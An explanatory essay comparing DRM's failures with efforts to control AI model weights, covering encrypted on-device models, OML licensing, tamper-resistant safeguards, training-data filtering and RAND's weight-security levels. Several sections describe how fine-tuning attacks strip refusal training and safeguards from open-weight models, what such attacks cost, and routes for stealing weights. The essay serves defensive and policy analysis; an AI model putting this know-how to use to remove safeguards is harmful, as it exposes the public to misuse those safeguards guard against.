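# Digital Rights Management and the Control of AI Model Weights

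## Why security engineers said digital copying cannot be prevented

Digital rights management (DRM) is technology designed to let customers use a digital file but not copy or alter it. Film studios, record companies and publishers pressed for it in the 1990s, when home computers and the internet made perfect copies cheap. From about 2000, some security engineers and campaigners argued that it could not work because the seller must give the customer both the locked file and the means to unlock it.

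People now make the same argument about artificial intelligence. A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights, the model's code and suitable hardware can run the model. Weights are stored in files, which can be copied. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. The weights of a closed model stay with the developer or its cloud hosts, and users send requests and receive outputs. A developer who releases weights but wants some lasting control over their use, for instance by building in refusals to help with dangerous tasks, seems to be in much the same position as a studio that sells a disc but wants some lasting control over copying. Whether the comparison holds depends on what the older argument establishes.

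### How DRM works

*Copyright and DRM*, a chapter of Anderson's (2020) security engineering textbook, describes the basic design of DRM. The seller encrypts the file, scrambling it so that only someone with the right key, a string of digits, can read it. The seller separately issues a licence containing the file's key, encrypted under another key that belongs to that one customer. The licence also contains machine-readable terms, such as how many times the customer may play a song or whether they may burn it to a CD. The player, a program or device that the seller trusts to obey those terms, opens the licence, decrypts the song and plays it.

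Keeping the licence separate from the file saves work, because a shop can encrypt a song once and send every buyer the same file with a different small licence. Microsoft built its Windows Media system this way. Each customer's player generated a public key, which the shop used to encrypt the licence, and a private key to open it. The player hid the private key on the customer's own disk. Microsoft also kept moving the code that handled the keys between unlikely parts of Windows, such as the error handler and little-known device drivers.

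This hiding was necessary because the key and the decrypted song both have to be on the customer's computer during playback, and the customer controls the computer. Hobbyists had exploited that control for years by running commercial programs under a debugger, a tool for watching and changing software as it runs, and removing every call to the copy-protection routines. Anderson notes that even paying customers often obtained the unprotected versions, which were easier to back up and generally more reliable.

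### The customer as attacker

Cory Doctorow, a science-fiction writer then working for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, explained the difficulty simply in a June 2004 talk to Microsoft's researchers, *Microsoft Research DRM talk* (Doctorow, 2004). In ordinary cryptography, he said, Alice sends Bob a message and Carol tries to read it. Carol may know exactly how the cipher works and may have intercepted the scrambled text, but she can't read the message without the key.

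In DRM, Bob is both the recipient and the attacker, and there is no third party like Carol. Alice sells Bob a DVD and a DVD player. Bob won't pay for a film he can't watch, so Alice has to give him the scrambled film, the cipher and the key. Doctorow concluded that such systems are broken in minutes or days, rarely months, even when the designers are clever and the algorithms are sound.

Doctorow gave two answers to the objection that DRM needs to stop only ordinary people. They are nearly all of the market, and most of them don't know how to extract a key from a player. His technical answer was that they don't need to break anything, because they can search for a copy that someone more skilled has already unlocked. His social answer was a story about a mother of three who tried to copy her *Toy Story* DVD onto a cassette so that her children would ruin the tape instead of the disc. A protection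 system called Macrovision spoiled the recording, and she didn't know that a gadget costing about $10 would have got round it. She had no wish to cheat anyone, but Doctorow expected her to download a free copy of the next film instead.

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier divided attackers into Joe User, whom almost any countermeasure stops, and Jane Hacker, whom none does, in *The Fallacy of Trusted Client Software* (Schneier, 2000). But Jane can write a point-and-click tool and give it to Joe. *The Futility of Digital Copy Prevention* (Schneier, May 2001) set out three "natural laws", which are that bits are inherently copyable, that software can encapsulate skill, as Jane's tool does, and that the network has no political boundaries. Because of the third, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the 1998 American law against tools for circumvention (defeating a technical protection so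 that people can use or copy the file freely), does not bind a website in a country without such a law.

Schneier concluded that nobody can make a digital file impossible to copy, just as nobody can make water dry. The argument depends mostly on the law about skill. A safe that keeps out 99.9% of burglars is a good safe, because its owner will probably never meet the one in a thousand who could open it. But a copy-protection scheme that stops 99.9% of hackers still fails, because the one who breaks it turns the method into a program that everyone else downloads.

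Some of these laws are firmer than others. The law that bits can be copied describes how computers work, but the law that skill spreads as software holds only where software alone can carry out the break. Dan Wallach, a computer scientist at Rice University, agreed with Schneier's conclusion, but a case in Wallach (2001), *Copy Protection Technology Is Doomed*, shows this limit. Sony put deliberate errors on its PlayStation game discs that ordinary CD burners would not write, and the console refused any disc without them. Hackers designed a cheap chip that supplied the errors to the console. The chip's code was free to download, but somebody still had to solder the chip into each console. Owners who couldn't do it themselves had to mail the machine to a vendor and pay a small fee. Wallach counted this as an easy defeat, and in engineering terms it was, but it took much more effort than downloading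 a program.

Biddle, England and two other Microsoft engineers stated the premises most carefully in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*. They assumed that some fraction of users will always get any widely distributed object in a form they can copy, that users will copy what is possible and interesting to copy, and that fast connections link users to each other. They used the phrase "break once, break everywhere" for a scheme in which the method that defeats one customer's player defeats all of them. Later users of the argument tend to forget that the paper defined "widely distributed" as sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous people, and expressly excluded military, industrial and personal secrets.

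### The DVD lock

The standard example is the Content Scrambling System (CSS), the encryption used on commercial DVDs. Hollywood would not release first-class films on the new discs without copy protection, so the electronics industry added CSS at the last minute. Anderson calls the episode an object lesson in how not to do it. The designers chose a 40-bit key, which allows about a trillion possibilities, to stay within American export rules on cryptography.

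The CSS cipher was weaker than its 40-bit key length suggested. On 30 October 1999, Stevenson (1999) reported in *More on CSS*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, an attack that recovered the key from six known bytes with a workload of about 2<sup>16</sup>, or some 65,000 steps instead of a trillion. This is why Anderson puts the effective key length at 16 bits. Nine days later, Stevenson (1999) wrote in *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System* that the cipher was so weak that the films would have been open to copying even if every manufacturer had locked its keys inside hardware.

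By then a program called DeCSS was already circulating. Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, wrote it with two anonymous collaborators. Schneier describes an attack on the video stream after the player had decrypted it, while Wallach and Anderson both describe reverse engineering, or working out how a finished program does its job. Both accounts involve a player running on a user's own PC. Another motive, besides free films, was to play DVDs on Linux. The DVD consortium required makers of software players to disguise their code, which ruled out an open-source player, so Linux users could not watch the discs they had bought. Schneier (1999), in *DVD Encryption Broken*, wrote that the break should surprise nobody, least of all the entertainment industry.

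The industry went to court and won injunctions against people who had posted DeCSS. Many programmers saw the injunctions as censorship, and the code began to appear on foreign websites, on T-shirts and in songs. Anderson judges that the lawsuits spread it more widely and made Hollywood look foolish. An American federal appeals court upheld the ban on distributing DeCSS in November 2001. In 2004 a Californian court threw out a separate injunction based on trade-secret law, because it found too little evidence that CSS was still secret when the judge granted the order. Norwegian prosecutors, at the studios' urging, charged Johansen with trespassing on a computer system, which by Doctorow's account was Johansen's own. He won his acquittal on appeal in 2003.

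CSS is less clear evidence for the general argument than its fame suggests, because Doctorow held that DRM fails even when the algorithms are good, and the CSS algorithm was terrible. The next generation of discs, HD DVD and Blu-ray, provided a better test. Their copy protection used a standard cipher with a 128-bit key, and the licensing body could revoke the keys of a compromised player. Even so, by April 2007 websites were publishing a key that let people copy the discs without breaking the cipher.

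DVDs sold very well even though their copy protection had failed completely. Biddle and colleagues, writing after DeCSS, observed that DVDs had succeeded beyond the industry's wildest expectations. According to Anderson, Disney was making most of its money from them by 2008. A film ran to about four gigabytes, which took hours to send over a home connection, while a rental cost a few dollars.

### Satellite television fights back

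Pay-TV operators had the same problem as the studios and, for a while, the same results. A satellite broadcaster scrambles its signal and sends it to everyone within the satellite's range. Each subscriber has a set-top box and a smartcard, a plastic card with a chip in it. The card holds a master key and uses it to compute a new short-lived key about every half-second. The box uses these short-lived keys to unscramble the picture. If a subscriber stops paying, the broadcaster transmits a command to shut down that card.

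Pirates opened the cards, probed the chips under a microscope, read out the secrets and sold clones. By mid-1995, Anderson reports, Britain's Sky-TV was losing 5% of its revenue to pirate cards, most of them sold by mail order from Dublin, where the trade was still legal. Pirates copied each new card within months of its release. Replacing every card cost several dollars per subscriber, and most subscriptions were under $20 a month, so the operators did not want to do it more than once a year.

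Between card replacements, pay-TV operators bought pirate cards, studied them, and broadcast small programs that made genuine cards and clones compute different answers. The clone then produced the wrong key and the screen stayed scrambled. One system arranged its keys in a tree, so that the operator could cut off a single leaked key and give ten million other subscribers a new one with fewer than fifty messages. A cable station advertised a free T-shirt but hid the phone number from legitimate viewers, so the calls gave it a list of the pirates' customers. Later cards had secret encryption algorithms built into the chip's circuitry, so an attacker had to trace thousands of logic gates. Only a handful of laboratories could do that, and the industry hired many of them as consultants.

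The industry also prosecuted pirates. Chris Cary, a British pirate, had paid a Canadian company $105,000 to reverse-engineer Sky's card. Sky placed a spy in his Dublin sales office, brought a private prosecution when the British authorities declined to, and had detectives track him to New Zealand after he absconded from an open prison. Anderson says the industry put the main commercial pirates out of business, but he gives no figure for piracy afterwards, so the size of the recovery is uncertain.

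Broadcasters fared better than DVD studios because they could change what they transmitted after a break, whereas anyone who broke the lock on DVDs had broken it for every disc already sold. Pirates of broadcasts also had to make and mail physical cards, so they ran businesses with premises and customers, which courts could shut down. The broadcasters' replaceable part was cheap, while Wallach pointed out that a studio that revokes the key of a hacked player also cuts off every honest owner of that model and then has to placate them. The operators defended access to the next broadcast and had never tried to stop subscribers from keeping a film once it was on the screen. Biddle and colleagues put the cost of a card for capturing video from the television at about $100.

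### What the obfuscation theorem proves

People sometimes cite a mathematical result about obfuscation as proof that DRM is impossible. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it still works but nobody can understand its code. A perfect obfuscator would help DRM because the seller could hide a key in the player and nobody could find it with a debugger.

*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010; full version of a paper first presented in 2001) precisely defines what an obfuscator should achieve. An obfuscator turns a program *P* into a program *O(P)* that computes the same function. *O(P)* is a "virtual black box" if anything someone can efficiently work out from its code, they could also work out by feeding inputs to *P* and looking at the outputs. The paper proves that no general method achieves this.

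A simplified version of the proof uses a program that contains a random password, a random reply and a secret. If the user enters the password, the program prints the reply. If the user enters the text of another program, the original program runs that text with the password as its input and prints the secret if the result equals the reply. An obfuscated copy still turns the password into the reply, however scrambled it is, so anyone who has the copy can enter its text as its own input and get the secret. Someone who could only send inputs remotely would have to guess a long random password. For this program, having the code is therefore strictly more useful than being able to query it, no matter how the code is scrambled.

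Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator works for every program, which leaves open whether a particular video player can hide a particular key. They called their counterexample "somewhat contrived" and wrote that some other precise and useful kind of unintelligibility might still exist. They also extended the result by constructing encryption and signature schemes whose secret key anyone can extract from any working program that uses it. Goldwasser and Kalai, in *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input*, argued that the problem is unlikely to be limited to contrived programs when the attacker may have some side information.

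In 2013, however, cryptographers found a candidate construction for one of the weaker definitions in the original paper, which asks only that nobody can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs that compute the same function. The construction was far from practical at first. In *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation*, Barak (2016) knew of only one implementation, which turned a circuit of 16 logic gates into 31 gigabytes.

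The theorem is about keeping secrets inside a program, whereas a film is the player's output. Even a perfect black box has to show the picture, which a viewer can record. The theorem is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the case against DRM.

In the 1990s Intel paid Anderson and his colleagues at Cambridge to spend two weeks attacking a prototype DVD player that its obfuscating compiler had produced. They got about halfway, and Intel told its customers that Cambridge couldn't break it. Johansen later broke it after a month's work on the code. Anderson concluded that surviving a two-week attack doesn't guarantee that a scheme will survive a four-week one, and nobody has a good way to estimate beforehand how long a given scheme will last.

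### Three claims in one slogan

"Copy protection doesn't work" can mean that copying is possible, that someone will break any protection that runs on the user's machine, or that protection is therefore useless. Writers on DRM switch between these claims, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

Security engineers' claim that protection on the user's machine will break is based on experience. Biddle and colleagues wrote that every software copy-protection system deployed up to then had been broken. The record also has a technical explanation, since the attacker has access to the machine that holds the key. But the claim does not include how long protection will last or what it would cost to break. Schneier thought secure hardware might hold off professionals for a few years, compared with weeks for a software player.

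The conclusion that protection is useless needs more than these two points. It also depends on how fast an unlocked copy spreads and how much the owner loses when it does. Biddle and colleagues reasoned that even sophisticated DRM is ineffective if copies reach everyone instantly, while even a weak scheme that breaks everywhere at once is highly effective if people share only within small isolated circles. Real cases fall in between. In 1981 Anderson worked for a firm whose stock-control software stopped every few months and displayed a fault number with a request to call technical support. This was really a licence check. A customer who understood the trick could easily have defeated it, but it worked because the person who saw the message was usually a junior clerk, who would phone as asked.

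Even when DRM can be broken, it can have large effects that its sponsors did not want. Programs that unlocked songs from Apple's iTunes shop appeared from time to time, and Apple patched its system in response. In January 2005 Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, told a DRM conference that stronger DRM would favour the few firms that ran the platforms over the more numerous firms that owned the music. By the end of that year the record companies, which had demanded DRM, were asking governments to force Apple to open up its version.

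Schneier conceded that copy control "keeps the honest honest", and that this is sometimes good enough. Whether it is depends on what the owner fears. A record company's losses grow with each unsold album, so it can tolerate a few people breaking its copy protection as long as most customers still find it easier to pay. Most people's honesty doesn't protect an owner who fears what a single hostile person might do with the file. If one capable attacker can break the protection in a month, it protects that owner for about a month, and the argument that breakable protection is useless is close to right.

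## Weights handed to users: can a released model be locked?

Someone who downloads a model's weights is in the position of Doctorow's Bob, holding both the file and the means to use it. Developers who release weights want different things from a lock. Some want to stop customers copying the file. Some don't mind copying if they are paid each time someone runs the model. Others give the model away and want only to stop people using it for serious harm, such as making a biological weapon.

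### Encrypted models inside phone apps

Many phone apps contain a small model that recognises faces or reads bank cards. Running it on the phone is fast and keeps the user's data off the network. Often the app's maker has licensed the model from a specialist firm that doesn't want competitors to have it, so some apps store the model encrypted. The app still has to decrypt the model to use it, which leaves the unencrypted weights in the phone's memory, as the decrypted song was in the media player.

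*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) measured how well this worked. The team collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran a model on the phone. Of these, 602 (41%) did not encrypt the model. The team then ran the apps that did, searched the phone's memory with a deliberately simple automated tool, and recovered models from 66% of them. A few developers had encrypted the model several times or encrypted the surrounding code as well, and the team recovered those models too.

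Many apps bought their models from the same suppliers, so extracting one model often affected several apps. Just 18 extracted models affected 347 apps, or 43% of all those with protected models. These percentages are six years old and may not describe today's apps. They were also a minimum, since a more skilled attacker would presumably have extracted more models. Sun and colleagues put the possible losses in the millions of dollars, and noted that a thief could also study a stolen face-recognition model to find images that fool it. The owner has some recourse for the commercial loss, since it can sue a rival firm that sells a product built on the stolen model.

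### OML: open files, licensed use

A more ambitious proposal lets anyone copy the file but makes it useless without the owner's permission. In *OML*, Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) call such a model open-access, monetizable and loyal. Several of them work for the Sentient Foundation, which grew out of a cryptocurrency and AI startup.

The user computes a short code from an input *x*, which the code need not reveal, and sends the code to the owner. If the owner approves, they sign the code with a secret key and return a token. With the right token, the released model's output must stay within a small amount, ε<sub>utility</sub>, of the original model's. With a wrong token or none, it must differ by more than a larger amount, ε<sub>robust</sub>. The user runs the model privately but needs a new token for every input.

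A developer cannot lock a released model by putting a check in front of it that stops it from running without a valid token, because the user can delete the check, just as hobbyists deleted calls to copy-protection routines. The check has to be mixed into the model's own arithmetic so thoroughly that removing it costs about as much as training the model again.

Cheng and colleagues prove that no such scheme can be perfect, because an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers can reconstruct the model from the answers alone. They estimate that, up to a constant factor, (*d* + log(1/δ))/ε² answers suffice, where *d* measures the complexity of the family of models the attacker must choose from, ε is the error the attacker will accept, and δ is the acceptable risk of failure. Halving the acceptable error roughly quadruples the number of answers. An owner therefore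 has to limit how many answers even paying customers receive, and a limit below this number does not guarantee protection, since a cleverer attacker may need fewer.

They also prove that a secure scheme exists if the weaker form of obfuscation from 2013 works for the model in question. That is still far too expensive for a large neural network. The designs that someone might actually build rest on other things:

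| Design | What its security rests on | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Permission check hidden by obfuscation | Nobody working out the disguised code | No proof of security |
| Weights decrypted only inside protected hardware | Trust in the chip's maker and design | Users need compatible hardware |
| Computation on encrypted numbers | Standard cryptographic assumptions | Often 1,000 to 100,000 times slower |
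| Secret fingerprints and cash deposits | Fear of losing the deposit | Catches misuse only afterwards |

Computing on encrypted numbers is the only one of these methods that has a security proof and doesn't require trusting a chip maker. But Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that existing tools can handle models with only tens of millions of parameters (weights), while large language models have billions or trillions. They expect tying a model to particular hardware to be useful only in niche cases.

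OML 1.0, the version that Cheng and colleagues built, uses fingerprints. Before release, the owner trains the model to give odd, secret replies to a set of secret questions. Companies that host the model sign a licence, put down a deposit and promise to report every use. Inspectors then send the secret questions to public services. If a service gives the secret reply and has no record of authorisation for that query, the company loses its deposit. A host that hides a fraction α of its traffic escapes detection on *n* secret questions with probability (1 − α)<sup>*n*</sup>. If it hides a tenth of its traffic, its chance of escaping detection on fifty questions is about 0.5%.

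In tests of OML 1.0, a model of about 7 billion parameters could hold around a thousand fingerprints with almost no loss of accuracy, and at least half typically survived ordinary fine-tuning. But OML 1.0 doesn't lock the model, because the host has the working weights from the first day. Cheng (2025), in slides on the same design, concedes that inspectors will not catch private use and that the owner cannot revoke a host's access. The design may be good enough for collecting fees from companies with public services and money at stake, but it doesn't stop a person from running the model at home to do harm.

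### Safeguards inside the weights

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can add filters, separate programs that block dangerous requests and replies. It can release the same filters with an open-weight model, but whoever downloads the package decides which parts to run. Casper and colleagues call these filters trivial to disable. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, agrees in its guide *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, but says the filters can still prevent accidents, stop unsophisticated users and save work for companies that want a safe product.

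A safeguard therefore has to be in the weights to work against someone who is trying to bypass it. The usual one is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to turn down harmful requests. Fine-tuning can undo this training, often in a handful of steps, each of which shows the model a small batch of examples and adjusts the weights slightly.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to build a tougher safeguard called TAR. They first suppressed a model's knowledge of a dangerous field, then repeatedly simulated an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusted the weights to keep the knowledge suppressed afterwards. They tested this on Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions on topics close to weapons work, where guessing scores 25%.

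On biosecurity, the unprotected model scored 70.5%. With TAR it scored 28.1%, and after 26 different fine-tuning attacks, most of 500 steps, it averaged 35.2%. Models protected by four other methods ended up between 61% and 66%. But TAR also lowered the model's score on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the three fields tested. It did much less to preserve refusals. After tampering, attempts to get harmful answers from the TAR model succeeded 63.9% of the time, against 72.5% for the ordinary model.

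Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, then tested the released TAR model. They repeated three of the original attacks five times each, changing only the randomness in training. Some runs failed, as the original paper had reported, but the best run of each attack raised the biosecurity score above 60%, close to the unprotected model's. Small changes to the training set-up made the attacks more reliable.

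This is a serious problem for a defence whose main result is an average over attacks, because an attacker can try several times and keep the best attempt. Qi and colleagues also point out that 20 of the 28 biosecurity attacks in the version they examined were variations on one method using one dataset. That version claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps, whereas the February 2025 revision claims hundreds. Qi and colleagues suggest that developers rate safeguards the way the safe industry rates safes. A "TL-15" rating means only that a safe should withstand an expert with a stated set of common tools for 15 minutes.

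Their most damaging result was that fine-tuning a TAR-protected model on text unrelated to weapons largely restored its biosecurity score. That text could not have taught the model the answers, so TAR had only made them hard to reach. This is similar to DRM, where the film is already on the disc and the customer lacks only a way to read it.

### Knowledge the model never learned

The alternative is to keep the knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text about dangerous biology. A keyword list flagged suspect documents. In one version, the team dropped all of them, about 8% of the main training set. In another, it used a second program to keep the harmless ones for the last phase of training. Filtering took less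 than 1% as much computing as training, and the team saw no loss of ability outside biology.

They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The longest attack ran for 10,000 steps over 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant scientific text. The filtered models still did much worse than an unfiltered one, and they resisted the attacks more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, which had exposed TAR's weakness, did not restore any of that knowledge.

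The comparison with DRM weakens here because a filtered model holds no locked copy of the missing knowledge. An attacker has no key to find or check to delete, and must instead collect the right text and pay for the computing to train the model on it. A better technique may lower that cost, but it can't extract knowledge the model doesn't have.

When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, however, the filtered models could use it about as well as the unfiltered one. It is unclear how much this helps an attacker, since someone who can find the right passage can also read it. Adding circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal handling of chosen topics, made the models worse at using such passages. No combination of defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied passages.

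Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. Casper and colleagues conclude that it works when developers remove a whole scientific field, but not against general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to answer harmful requests. They also cite a test in which filtering was ineffective on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Filtering is awkward for computer security because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

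Evaluations from 2026 cover more kinds of attack than earlier ones. *TamperBench* runs nine kinds against 21 open-weight models, and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* finds that safeguards built to resist fine-tuning remain brittle under tampering that needs no training.

### What it costs to break a safeguard

The 10,000-step attack on the filtered models took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. That is 34 chip-hours, or roughly $200 at $6 an hour. Casper and colleagues likewise warn that thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars. The filtered models largely withstood this attack, so $200 is a lower bound on the price of breaking them, but it is the best figure available.

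Suppose a developer wants the cost of breaking a safeguard to stay above $10,000 for three years while the world prepares other defences. If hardware delivers 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year, and better methods cut the computing needed to a third each year, the cost falls 4.2-fold a year, or about 74-fold over three years. The safeguard would therefore have to cost about $740,000 to break today, some 3,700 times the $200 figure. If only the hardware improves, the cost falls 2.7-fold over three years, and the safeguard would have to cost about $27,000 to break today, still well over a hundred times the $200 figure.

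The faster rate is less certain because methods improve in jumps, and nobody has shown that everything that lowers the cost of training lowers the cost of undoing a safeguard equally. It's also unclear how the cost of undoing a safeguard changes with model size, since each step costs more on a larger model, but larger models tend to learn from fewer examples.

Nobody will pay more to break a safeguard than it would cost to train a similar model without one, so Tamirisa and colleagues exclude attackers with enough computing to do that training. Training one of the 6.9-billion-parameter models on its 550 billion tokens took about 2.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> arithmetic operations, by the usual rule of six per parameter per token. At typical speeds that is around 16,000 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip, or roughly $100,000 at the same hourly price. So no safeguard on a model this small could be worth $740,000.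 The limit is higher for a much larger model because it costs more to train, but that cost also falls every year.

All these prices are for the first person to break the safeguard. That person can publish the altered model, and everyone else can download it without paying to break the safeguard again, which is Schneier's point about skill turned into software. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, according to Casper and colleagues, who also report that altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. A $10,000 price therefore protects the public only if nobody willing to spend that much is also willing to share the result. It may still hold back someone who has to work alone and needs a rare ability that no published model has yet.

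### Marks that identify a copy

A developer that can't prevent a leak may still want to know who was responsible. Software companies and publishers have long marked copies with the customer's name. Anderson describes business programs that showed the registered user's name and company on the screen, and journal PDFs that carry his university's name and a serial number. In *Copyright and DRM*, he thinks such marks discourage honest customers from passing copies to colleagues but don't stop pirates, who can register under false names.

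Developers can mark weights in a similar way, either by adding a faint pattern to the numbers or by training the model to give secret replies like those in OML 1.0. Researchers can also compare two sets of weights statistically to see whether one model descends from the other, even if neither set is marked. The UK AI Security Institute says people can get round these techniques with some effort, but compares them to fingerprinting in criminal forensics, which is useful even though criminals can wear gloves. It thinks the main obstacle is getting the websites that distribute models to adopt these techniques.

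A mark that identifies the model can show that a company is using it without a licence. To identify the person who leaked it, the developer has to give each recipient a differently marked copy and keep a record of who got which. This is possible when a model goes to a few dozen known partners, but it makes little sense when anyone may download the same file anonymously. Recipients can also merge their copies, which Cheng lists among the attacks that can weaken or remove fingerprints. If the mark survives, the developer knows whom to sue or cut off, but the people who downloaded the leaked copy still have it.

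## Weights kept on the developer's servers: how this differs from DRM

DRM puts both a locked copy of a work and the key to it on the customer's computer. When a company keeps a model on its own servers, the customer's computer holds neither the weights nor a key, so a debugger there would show only the text going out and coming back. The company still has to keep the weights secret, but it can do so by ordinary means, such as locked rooms, passwords, guards and a short list of people with access.

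In 2008 Anderson wrote that "software-as-a-service may be the ultimate copyright protection or DRM for software", because customers who use a program over the internet can't buy it, keep an old version or run it offline. He repeated the remark in *Copyright and DRM* in 2020. By then most of the software industry sold such subscriptions and, in his view, no longer had a copy-protection problem. The arrangement is older than DRM. Early mainframe owners ran the payroll for other firms, which paid for the service and never saw the software.

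A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers because chatbot users receive only answers, however many questions they ask. A streaming service has to send the whole film to the viewer, so web browsers still contain DRM to make Netflix videos harder to copy.

Keeping the weights also makes filters much more useful, because customers can't switch them off. In 2026 Anthropic used the same weights for two products. Fable 5 had broad filters against dangerous requests, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was open only to invited customers. If customers could have downloaded the weights, they could have turned Fable 5 into Mythos 5.

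### How many people hold the file

Biddle and colleagues limited their argument to objects sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous people. A short calculation shows how much depends on that condition. Suppose *n* people or organisations hold a copy of a file, and each leaks it with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all of them keep it safe is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance of at least one leak is

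1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If, for illustration, each holder independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking a copy (*p* = 0.001), the chance of at least one leak is about 2% with 20 holders, 50% with about 700, and over 99.9% with 10,000. A popular DVD has far more than 10,000 owners, so a studio has to assume that some of them will copy it, while a developer that gives only 20 trusted employees access to its weights doesn't have to assume a leak.

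Having few holders helps much less against a strong attacker. A capable state that can hack, bribe or threaten people might raise *p* to 0.1, and the chance of a leak is then 88% even with only 20 holders. With five, it is still 41%. The risk also grows over time. If each holder has a 0.001 chance of leaking in any one year, 20 holders have about an 18% chance of at least one leak over ten years.

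In practice, the risks from different holders are not independent. If 20 employees reach the weights through the same server, a flaw in that server puts the weights at risk even if every employee is honest, and removing ten employees' access doesn't fix the flaw.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), is a widely used guide to keeping *p* small. Its team interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies and government specialists, and listed 38 ways someone might obtain a model's weights. These include unpatched software, stolen passwords, bribed employees, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins. Attackers had already used the vast majority of them against real targets of some kind. Eight were probably feasible only for state-backed groups.

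Spending heavily to block one route of attack doesn't make up for neglecting another, since an attacker can steal the weights from a forgotten copy on a badly guarded machine, however well the first copy is protected. RAND therefore grouped its measures into five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each of which includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
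|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and two-step login |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Encrypted weights, kept only on servers in guarded buildings |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and dishonest employees | Restricted software for working with the weights; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing; hardware limits on outgoing data; four layers |
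| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Storage on a completely isolated network; eight layers |

RAND's urgent advice to companies was to gather all copies of the weights onto a few monitored systems, give fewer people access, watch for dishonest insiders and hire skilled outsiders to try to break in. It thought companies could do most of this within about a year. SL5 was not possible in 2024, and RAND warned that some measures needed against the strongest states might take five years to develop. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, May 2026) is a first version of a standard for that level.

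The experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND suggests easing the conflict by letting researchers use the weights through software that runs their experiments but makes the file hard to copy. Researchers who work that way no longer hold the weights in quite the sense used in the formula.

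They disagreed even more about state attackers. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by the most capable states. If the second group is right, Schneier's pessimism about Jane Hacker does apply to closed models, but only for a handful of attackers, who are unlikely to give Joe User a point-and-click tool.

### What level developers have reached

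METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared 12 safety policies published by AI developers and found that protection of weights was a standard part of such policies by March 2025. The level of protection varies between policies. Google DeepMind's framework has recommended levels from about SL2 to about SL4, depending on what a model can do. An earlier version of Anthropic's scaling policy required protection against theft by non-state attackers once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction.

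Actual security seems to be at about the third level (SL3). In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. That should keep out criminal gangs but not skilled government hackers. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, adds that Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of RAND's assessments, saying RAND had made them without access to the company's internal systems.

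But Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that its safeguards could not handle sophisticated insiders, or states using chains of previously unknown software flaws, and that no leading developer could stop these attackers. *Closing the AI Security Gap* likewise puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. Anthropic's admission is better evidence than the anonymous assessments, because the company had good reason to present its security well.

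Some break-ins have required far fewer resources than a state has. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes how researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude. An intruder in a company's systems would still have to reach its weights and copy them out, and RAND's higher security levels protect the weights with several further barriers.

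Weights are also easier to guard than the knowledge of how to make them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a given performance in language models about every eight months. A company can keep its weights on a few servers, but its researchers know these methods and may reveal one in a conversation or a conference talk. A rival that learns enough of them can train a comparable model without stealing anything from the servers, if it has the computing power and the data.

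### Confidential computing

Encrypting weights on a disk doesn't protect them while the model is running, as Sun and colleagues showed with phone apps. Confidential computing is meant to protect them during that time. The processor sets aside part of its memory, encrypts the contents and keeps the key inside the chip, so even the machine's administrator sees only scrambled data. The chip can also sign a statement identifying the software it is running. The owner of the weights checks this statement and sends the key for decrypting the weights only if the software is the approved version.

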